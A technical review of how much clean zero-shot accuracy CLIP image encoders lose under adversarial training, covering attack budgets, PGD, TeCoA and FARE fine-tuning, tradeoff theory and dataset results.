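# Zero-shot accuracy lost when CLIP encoders are made adversarially robust

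## How CLIP classifies images and how it is made robust

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Given the names of categories, it can sort images into them without having been trained to recognise those categories. An attacker can bring its accuracy close to zero by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Training can remove much of this weakness, but the resulting model usually classifies ordinary images less accurately. The size of that loss depends on the dataset, the strength of the attack, the training method, the model and the baseline used for comparison.

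### Two encoders and one shared space

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (its embedding), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each step of this contrastive training takes a batch of N images and their N captions, then raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The batch size was 32,768, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

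Classification reuses this matching. The user writes a sentence for each category, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the category whose sentence lies closest to the image. In the notation of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, the answer for an image x is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, K the number of categories and t_k the sentence for category k. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax: the exponential of each scaled similarity, divided by the sum of all of them.

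The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the default sentence gave 1.3 points more accuracy than the category name alone, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5 points. Two papers can therefore correctly report different accuracies for the same CLIP weights.

In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to mean recognising kinds of object absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues use it more loosely, for testing a model on datasets it was not trained on, so CLIP may well have seen thousands of captioned pictures of cats before it is tested on cats. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all of them.

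### How a small change flips the answer

Suppose CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as "cat", "dog" or "car". The similarities below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them with a scaling constant of 100.

| Category | Similarity, clean image | Probability | Similarity, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 88% | 0.24 | 12% |
| dog | 0.25 | 12% | 0.26 | 88% |
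| car | 0.18 | under 0.1% | 0.19 | under 0.1% |

No similarity moved by more than 0.03, and yet a confident right answer became an equally confident wrong one. What counts is the lead of "cat" over "dog", which went from 0.02 to −0.02. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, write the change in such a lead as

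$$\big(s_{\text{cat}} - s_{\text{dog}}\big)^{\top} \Delta r$$

where the s are the two text embeddings, Δr is the shift of the image embedding, and all embeddings have length 1. A shift at right angles to the line between the two text embeddings leaves this particular choice alone. A much smaller shift along that line can reverse it, and an attacker looks for exactly such a shift.

### Perturbation budgets, PGD and AutoAttack

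An attacker who can change an image without limit can defeat any classifier, so every robustness figure needs a limit on the changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. At 2/255, a red value of 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can become anything from 118 to 122. The attacker can change all the values at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255.

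Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, even at the smaller budget. In tests by Cui and colleagues, one of its smaller versions averaged 65.60% accuracy over 16 datasets on clean images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255. This weakness is common among image-and-text models. SigLIP, a later one, ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of the clean photographs in a retrieval test and for 1.0% of the attacked ones.

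The usual way to find a harmful change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker knows the model's weights and computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (the number that training tries to make small). All pixel values then take a small step in the harmful direction. Any value that has left the budget goes back to its edge, and the procedure repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

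$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

with α the step size, L the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and Π the return to the budget. They started PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the loss rose quickly and levelled off at much the same height each time. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

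Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the loss it usually maximizes, whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model thousands of times. Studies of CLIP often run only the two PGD versions to save time.

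Robust accuracy is the share of images for which the attack found no change that causes a misclassification. The attack may miss such changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack inflates it. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images classified correctly, does not depend on an attack.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues gave this its standard form:

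$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For fixed weights θ, the inner maximum is the highest loss that a perturbation δ can cause without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data D, small. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the attacked images, and moves on to the next batch. The attacks have to be recomputed each time because they exploit the current weights, which change with every update.

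The clean image is one of the permitted versions (δ = 0), so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. But the objective measures only the worst-case loss, so a model that gives up some clean accuracy to lower its worst-case loss still improves on the objective.

With CLIP, θ normally includes only the image encoder's weights, and the text encoder stays frozen. Methods differ mainly in the loss. For example, TeCoA pulls an attacked image's embedding towards the text embedding of its correct category, while FARE keeps it close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image.

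### Adversarial fine-tuning and adversarial pretraining

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that the extra computation is often five to ten times that of normal training, and CLIP already takes a lot of computation to train. Most researchers therefore use adversarial fine-tuning, in which they train the image encoder of a finished CLIP a little further on attacked images. Schlarmann and colleagues did this for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP.

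Adversarial pretraining includes attacks in CLIP's training from the start. Wang and colleagues did this on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images and captions, and their encoder processed about 5.8 billion samples. Two passes through ImageNet come to about 2.6 million, less than a two-thousandth of that. The largest run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Only the image encoder was trained from scratch. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed frozen.

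Fine-tuning also changes which results count as zero-shot. Once an encoder has been trained on attacked ImageNet images and their labels, its ImageNet accuracy is supervised, and only its accuracy on other datasets measures zero-shot transfer. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that adversarially fine-tuned models beat the original CLIP on clean images from the fine-tuning dataset, but their clean accuracy on other datasets fell significantly. An average that includes the fine-tuning dataset can therefore understate the loss in zero-shot accuracy.

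Some defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) divides existing work on CLIP into adversarial fine-tuning, adversarial prompt tuning and test-time defences. Prompt tuning learns extra prompt tokens while the encoders stay frozen. At test time, Xing and colleagues add their own perturbation to a suspicious image to push its embedding away from where the attacker left it. Any clean accuracy lost with these methods does not come from retraining the encoder.

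### What the model names mean

Most image encoders in this literature are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and its naming scheme. In a name such as ViT-L/14, the letter after the hyphen gives the size of the network (B for Base, L for Large, H for Huge), and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels. An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches of width P.

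| Name | Layers | Parameters, original design | Patch width | Patches in a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 86 million | 32 pixels | 49 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 307 million | 14 pixels | 256 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 632 million | 14 pixels | 256 |

A larger number after the slash thus means a model that divides the image more coarsely and needs less compute. According to *FlexiViT* (2022), smaller patches make the sequence longer and the model slower but more expressive. ViT-L/14 has about three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-B/32 and uses about five times as many patches, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of model size from that of patch size. A suffix such as 336 gives the width of the input image in pixels when it differs from 224. A ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels handles 576 patches.

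### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

People use "the cost of robustness" for two differences in accuracy, which can be far apart in size. The clean-accuracy loss is the clean accuracy of a non-robust reference model minus that of the robust model. The other difference, which we can call the clean-robust gap, is a single model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Clean-robust gap |
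|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| Robust model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Switching to the robust model lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 70% to 60%, a clean-accuracy loss of 10 points. Attacks can lower the robust model's accuracy by another 20 points, to 40%, and this further drop is the model's gap. If the attacker's budget doubles to 4/255 and robust accuracy drops to 20%, the gap grows to 40 points and the clean-accuracy loss is still 10.

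A model can have a small gap between clean and robust accuracy and still have lost much of its clean accuracy. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a gap of zero, because no attack can change its output, but its clean-accuracy loss is very large. The two quantities can also rank real models in opposite orders. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their encoders with an original CLIP that averaged 73.1% over 13 zero-shot datasets. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy and had a gap of 23.9 points at that budget. Its TeCoA counterpart had a smaller gap, 16.4 points, but lost more than twice as much clean accuracy, 13.1 points.

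The measured loss also depends on which model the robust one is compared with. An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP can be compared with the same CLIP before fine-tuning. An adversarially pretrained CLIP has no earlier version, so a controlled comparison would require training an ordinary CLIP of the same size on the same data, which is expensive. Wang and colleagues instead compare their ViT-H/14 with smaller ViT-L/14 models trained on other data, so their figures combine the accuracy lost to robustness with the benefits of size and data.

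### Why the loss matters outside classification

Besides labeling photographs, CLIP's image encoder also supplies the visual input for larger systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. In these systems, a language model receives the encoder's output instead of the image, so it can't use any visual information the encoder loses.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at a budget of 2/255 to make it produce a sentence of their choosing. They succeeded in all 150 attempts when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder, and in none when it used any of their four robust encoders. On clean images, however, LLaVA's average score over four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 with the original CLIP to 71.1 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and 61.6 with the TeCoA encoder trained at the same budget. Both of these encoders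 also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the picture.

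## Theory: why robustness might cost accuracy

A robust model may lose clean accuracy because the task itself makes accuracy and robustness incompatible, or because its training used too little data, too small a network or a poor method. Theorists have constructed simple problems in which each of these explanations holds. Nearly all of these problems involve a classifier trained and tested on the same categories, so applying the results to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy requires further argument.

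### A task on which no classifier has both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time.

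Averaging the weak features works far better, because their noise largely cancels:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\eta y, \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its mean is 3/√d from zero on the correct side, which is three standard deviations. The average therefore has the correct sign with probability 99.87%, which is this classifier's clean accuracy.

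Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 when d is 10,000. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1. The attacker's limit of 2η = 6/√d is below 1 whenever d exceeds 36, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

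| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at budget 2η |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Relative to the averaging classifier, the robust one has a clean-accuracy loss of 4.87 points and no gap between clean and robust accuracy.

Mixing the two kinds of feature does not avoid the conflict. Let p be the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. Let A be the probability that a classifier errs when both kinds of feature point to the right label, and B the probability that it follows the strong feature when the two disagree. On clean data the weak features point the right way, and under this attack they point the wrong way, so

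$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = (1-p)A + pB$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a B of at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which caps its robust accuracy at 19%. In general, a clean error of δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1−p), or 19δ here. The cap is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last cap. More training data cannot raise the caps, because they follow from the data distribution.

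Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a standard type of linear classifier relies on the weak features after ordinary training but gives them zero weight after adversarial training. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes a similar effect in neural networks. In the paper's model, learning an additional feature of a class always reduces clean training error but can increase robust error, in which case adversarial training does not push the network to learn it.

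The weakness of the example is the size of the attack. Suppose the true label is +1, the strong feature is correct, and the attacked weak features average −η. The strong feature favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak ones favour −1 by e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew the whole distribution would therefore judge −1 more likely, by roughly 3.5 million to 1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such a shift does not produce an adversarial example under its definition. By contrast, a photograph of a cat whose pixel values have changed by 2/255 is still plainly a photograph of a cat. Tsipras and colleagues' partial answer is that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get some of their accuracy from patterns that people ignore, and would lose that accuracy under robust training.

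### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a classifier f into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that f misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that f classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can push across its decision boundary. Boundary error therefore equals the gap between clean and robust accuracy. For example, a model with 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy has a natural error of 40%, a boundary error of 20% and a robust error of 60%.

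The split is true by definition, so it applies equally to CLIP on a dataset it has never seen. It does not settle whether reducing one part must increase the other, but Zhang and colleagues give an example where it must. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The correct classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, and perturbing the input never changes its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

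Their training method, TRADES, puts a separate term in the loss for each part:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here φ is a smooth stand-in for counting mistakes. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second term, which doesn't use the label, penalizes any difference between the answers on the clean input X and the attacked input X′. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the correct classifier, and a very small λ leads to one that always gives the same answer.

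### How far apart the classes are

Both examples involve classes that overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are like that. For every training image they found the nearest one with a different label, where the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest distances were:

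| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad groups such as dogs and birds) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. A value above 2 in the last column means an attacker cannot move two images from different classes to the same point. The distance in Restricted ImageNet is more than ten times the 4/255 budget common in work on CLIP.

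Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect robust classifier exists when classes are separated in this way. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class, so a change smaller than r leaves it less than r from that class and more than r from every other, and its classification stays the same. They conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model partly supports this. It classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, so it fit the training data but had trouble generalizing.

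The proof, however, assumes full knowledge of which images belong to each class, and the measurements cover only finite samples. A finite sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the separation test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost certainly differ by several units in at least one of them, far more than 0.12, which is twice the budget. A classifier that memorized the sample could be perfectly accurate and robust on it, although no classifier can be both on the full distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. Separation removes one reason to think the loss is inevitable, but it does not establish whether a network can learn the robust classifier from the images available.

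They also did not measure all 1,000 ImageNet categories, or the fine-grained datasets of aircraft and pet breeds on which researchers often test CLIP. Those classes would probably pass too, because almost any two different photographs differ greatly in at least one pixel. CLIP's task is also harder because it must find the boundary between two classes from their names alone.

### How much data robustness needs

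*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes centred on θ and −θ. The vector θ has d entries of size about 1, and each feature has random noise of size about d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier. Over d features, the evidence for the right class adds up to about d, which exceeds the noise.

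An attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and that sum is about d × d^(1/4), so the attack succeeds once ε is much above d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attacker's shift then drops below d when

$$\frac{\epsilon\, d\, d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

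up to constants. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can manage with many fewer: below about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%. The result depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each attacked value back to the nearer of the two undoes a small attack, and one example is enough again.

This theorem is about robust accuracy. With unlimited data, a single classifier in the Gaussian model is both accurate and robust. The theorem also assumes that the learner has only the n examples to learn from. CLIP has already learned a lot before fine-tuning starts, so the number of fine-tuning images does not correspond directly to n.

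Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how a shortage of data can also reduce clean accuracy. They assume that perturbations never change the correct output and that a perfect robust predictor exists. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Robust training adds a perturbed version, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1).

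The learner has split the weight between x₁, which matters, and x₂, which does not. This causes large errors on clean data if x₂ varies much more than x₁. The table gives the average squared error on clean data when the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 10.

| Training | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| With the perturbed example | ½ and ½ | 2.75 |
| With the perturbed example and unlabelled data | 10/11 and 1/11 | 0.09 |

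The last row applies the idea behind robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels many unlabelled inputs, and the robust model is then trained to resist perturbations while matching those labels as closely as possible. The unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies, so training can avoid putting weight on x₂. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy relative to standard training on the labelled images, and adding 500,000 unlabelled images reduced that loss to 3.4 points.

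FARE is similar in that it also trains a robust model to match the original model's outputs on unlabelled images. But FARE usually uses ImageNet images, while the guarantee requires unlabelled data from the test distribution. For zero-shot CLIP, that would mean images resembling those in every downstream dataset.

More training data does not help in every model. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) analyzes a linear problem in which extra data always improves a robust model's test performance when the attacker is weak. When the attacker is strong, extra data makes performance worse, possibly after a short initial improvement. At medium strength, performance can improve, decline and improve again. Results from small experiments also conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the clean-accuracy loss shrink on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew, while Tsipras and colleagues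 found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small samples of MNIST and reduced it on large ones.

### How large the network must be

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be too complicated for a given network to represent. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this explanation to *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), but doubt that it applies to modern networks, which can fit even random labels.

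Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a network needs about nd parameters to fit n training examples smoothly, where d is the number of input values and "smoothly" means that small input changes cause only small output changes. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters are enough. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, nd is about 190 billion, some 300 times the number of parameters in a ViT-H/14.

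Their proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian data under which any smooth function stays near its average on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that about n parameters may be enough. For ImageNet that is 1.3 million, far fewer than any CLIP encoder has. All current models fall between the two papers' parameter counts, so these results don't show which models are too small. Both concern how smoothly a network can fit its training data, so neither gives a figure for clean accuracy, let alone for accuracy on categories outside that data.

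### Categories absent from robust training

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a condition that applies to any set of categories. Let g be an encoder and let a linear classifier on top of it give category k the score W_k · g(x). A change δ cannot alter the answer y if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \min_{j\neq y} \frac{|W_y\cdot g(x) - W_j\cdot g(x)|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

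For CLIP, the W_k can be the text embeddings of the category names and g the image embedding scaled to length 1. The predicted category then stays the same if, for every other category, the image embedding moves less than the predicted category's lead divided by the distance between the two categories' text embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a related bound on similarity changes for FARE.

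The condition holds for unseen categories, but embeddings that move little under attack on the source dataset may move much more on other datasets. Nern and colleagues measured how far attacks moved the embeddings of an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet. The average was 2.75 on a set of landscape and street photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on small pictures of clothing. The theorem does not cover clean accuracy.

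*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) covers both contrastive and supervised pretraining. In its model, each input is a sparse combination of basic features. Adversarial pretraining leads each unit of the network to respond to a single feature, and the resulting robustness carries over to a classifier later trained on clean data. This requires new tasks to use the same features, though they may combine them differently. That requirement is more plausible for pretraining on web-scale data than for fine-tuning on ImageNet, whose photographs contain few of the cues needed for satellite images or medical scans.

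*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) has the newest result and the one closest to a test on unseen tasks. It considers a simplified transformer trained on many two-class problems, which share the same class mean μ and covariance Σ but are each rotated at random. For a new problem, the model receives clean labelled examples in its input, and its weights stay fixed. With enough examples, an adversarially pretrained model approaches the best robust accuracy possible for any classifier, while an ordinarily pretrained one does not.

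Even so, robustness can cost clean accuracy when data are unlimited. In the coordinates shared by all the problems, the best classifiers have the weights

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the budget. Adding τ to every variance reduces the weights most for features with little noise. These can be excellent guides on clean data even when their means are small, and a small attack can reverse them. If all features are equally noisy, the two sets of weights point in the same direction and robustness costs nothing. The setting differs from CLIP's in two ways: the model sees labelled examples of each new task, and every new task comes from the same family as the training tasks.

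Zero-shot accuracy can also fall through forgetting, which these theorems don't cover and which could matter more than the conflict they describe. A feature with little value for ImageNet's categories may be the strong feature for a dataset of textures or road signs. If adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet removes that feature, accuracy on the other dataset falls, even though a robust encoder could have kept it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, so measuring how much of the loss is due to robustness would require a control model fine-tuned for equally long on clean images.

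### Three predictions

If the analysis of Raghunathan and colleagues applies to CLIP, more training data should reduce the accuracy loss, most clearly at small perturbation budgets. New kinds of images should help zero-shot accuracy more than additional images of the same categories. If the accuracy loss instead levels off well above zero as broad training data increases, that would favour the explanation of Tsipras and colleagues. A fair test keeps the model, the budget and the number of training steps fixed.

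If current encoders are too small to be both smooth and accurate, more capacity should also reduce the accuracy loss. Testing this requires comparing each robust encoder with a non-robust model of matching size and training data. If the loss stays constant as both models grow, that would count against the capacity explanation, at least over the range of sizes tested.

If zero-shot accuracy drops because short fine-tuning stops too early, longer robust training on broad data should shrink the loss. Longer training on a narrow source dataset may instead cause forgetting, so that clean accuracy rises on that dataset but zero-shot accuracy falls elsewhere. In the models of Tsipras and colleagues and of Kumano, even a fully trained robust classifier has lower clean accuracy than a standard one, so extra training steps could not remove the loss.

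## Accuracy measured dataset by dataset

A robust CLIP model's loss of clean accuracy varies more between datasets than between training methods. One adversarially fine-tuned model lost less than 1 point on photographs of common objects and animals but 37 points on satellite images. The most detailed figures come from a comparison of two training methods, TeCoA and FARE.

### TeCoA: training against category names

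Mao, Geng and colleagues set out the problem of making CLIP robust on tasks outside its fine-tuning data in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), compares an attacked ImageNet image z with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet categories. If s_k(z) is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of category k, and y is the correct category, the loss is

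$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s_y(z)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(s_k(z)/\tau\big)}$$

Dividing by τ equals multiplying by CLIP's scaling constant of about 100. In the invented cat photograph example, the loss is 0.13 for the clean image and 2.13 for the attacked one. Training changes the image encoder's weights until the attacked image is again closer to "cat" than to "dog".

Mao and colleagues trained the original TeCoA model by fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 for ten epochs at a budget of 1/255, using PGD attacks with only two steps. This raised robust accuracy by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trains its own TeCoA models with ten steps and two epochs because these settings perform better. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which worked better than fine-tuning only when the loss did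 not use text.

The 31-point average includes ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, and measures only the gain under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues later tested the original TeCoA weights on 13 zero-shot datasets and found a mean clean accuracy of 50.3%, down from 64.1% for the same CLIP model before fine-tuning.

### FARE: training against the original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute part of this drop in accuracy to TeCoA's fixed list of category names. The TeCoA loss depends only on an image's position relative to the 1,000 ImageNet names, so fine-tuning can badly distort the embeddings of images from other categories. For example, ImageNet has a single category for airliners. The loss is low when every airliner image lies close to the word "airliner", and it does not rise if a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320 end up with the same embedding, even though a dataset of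 aircraft models requires telling them apart.

Their other criticism is that TeCoA can change an embedding's length without changing the loss, because the loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. This matters for systems such as LLaVA, which use the embedding without normalizing its length, although retraining the layer that connects the encoder to the language model could repair the damage. Changes in length cannot explain a loss in zero-shot accuracy, because zero-shot classification also uses only direction, so only the criticism of the fixed list is relevant to the accuracies in this section.

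FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor text. It penalizes the distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The loss is at least the squared distance between the clean image's original and fine-tuned embeddings, because z can be the clean image itself. A low loss means that fine-tuning has kept the clean embedding close to its original position and that attacks cannot move the image's embedding far from that position.

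Schlarmann and colleagues measured these distances on 500 ImageNet validation images, with attacks at 4/255.

| Encoder | Mean squared shift, clean images | Mean squared shift, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA-2 moved the clean embeddings about seven times as far as FARE-2 in squared distance. Part of that movement may be a change in length, which does not harm classification. Cui and colleagues removed the effect of length by scaling every embedding to length 1. In their tests of smaller models on 15 zero-shot datasets, the mean squared shift on clean images was 0.444 for TeCoA and 0.161 for FARE, a ratio of less than three.

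### Whether the similarity bound protects a decision

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small shift of the image embedding cannot greatly change its similarity to any text. For an image x and a text t, their Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

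where φ_FT is the fine-tuned encoder. The proof scales both image embeddings to length 1. The similarity to a text of length 1 cannot change by more than the distance between these scaled embeddings. That distance comes partly from the shift itself and partly from the difference between the two lengths used for scaling. The difference in length is never larger than the shift, so together they add up to at most twice the shift, divided by the length.

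Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning shifts it by 1. Every similarity then changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. A tighter limit is about 0.1, because a shift of 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most the angle whose sine is 0.1, which leaves the two embeddings about 0.1 apart when scaled to length 1.

Even a limit of 0.1 is too loose to protect most decisions. The similarity to "cat" could fall by 0.1 while the similarity to "dog" rises by 0.1, so "cat" is certain to stay ahead only if it leads by more than 0.2 (or 0.4 under the theorem as stated). With a scaling constant of 100, a 99% probability for one of two categories corresponds to a lead of only 0.046.

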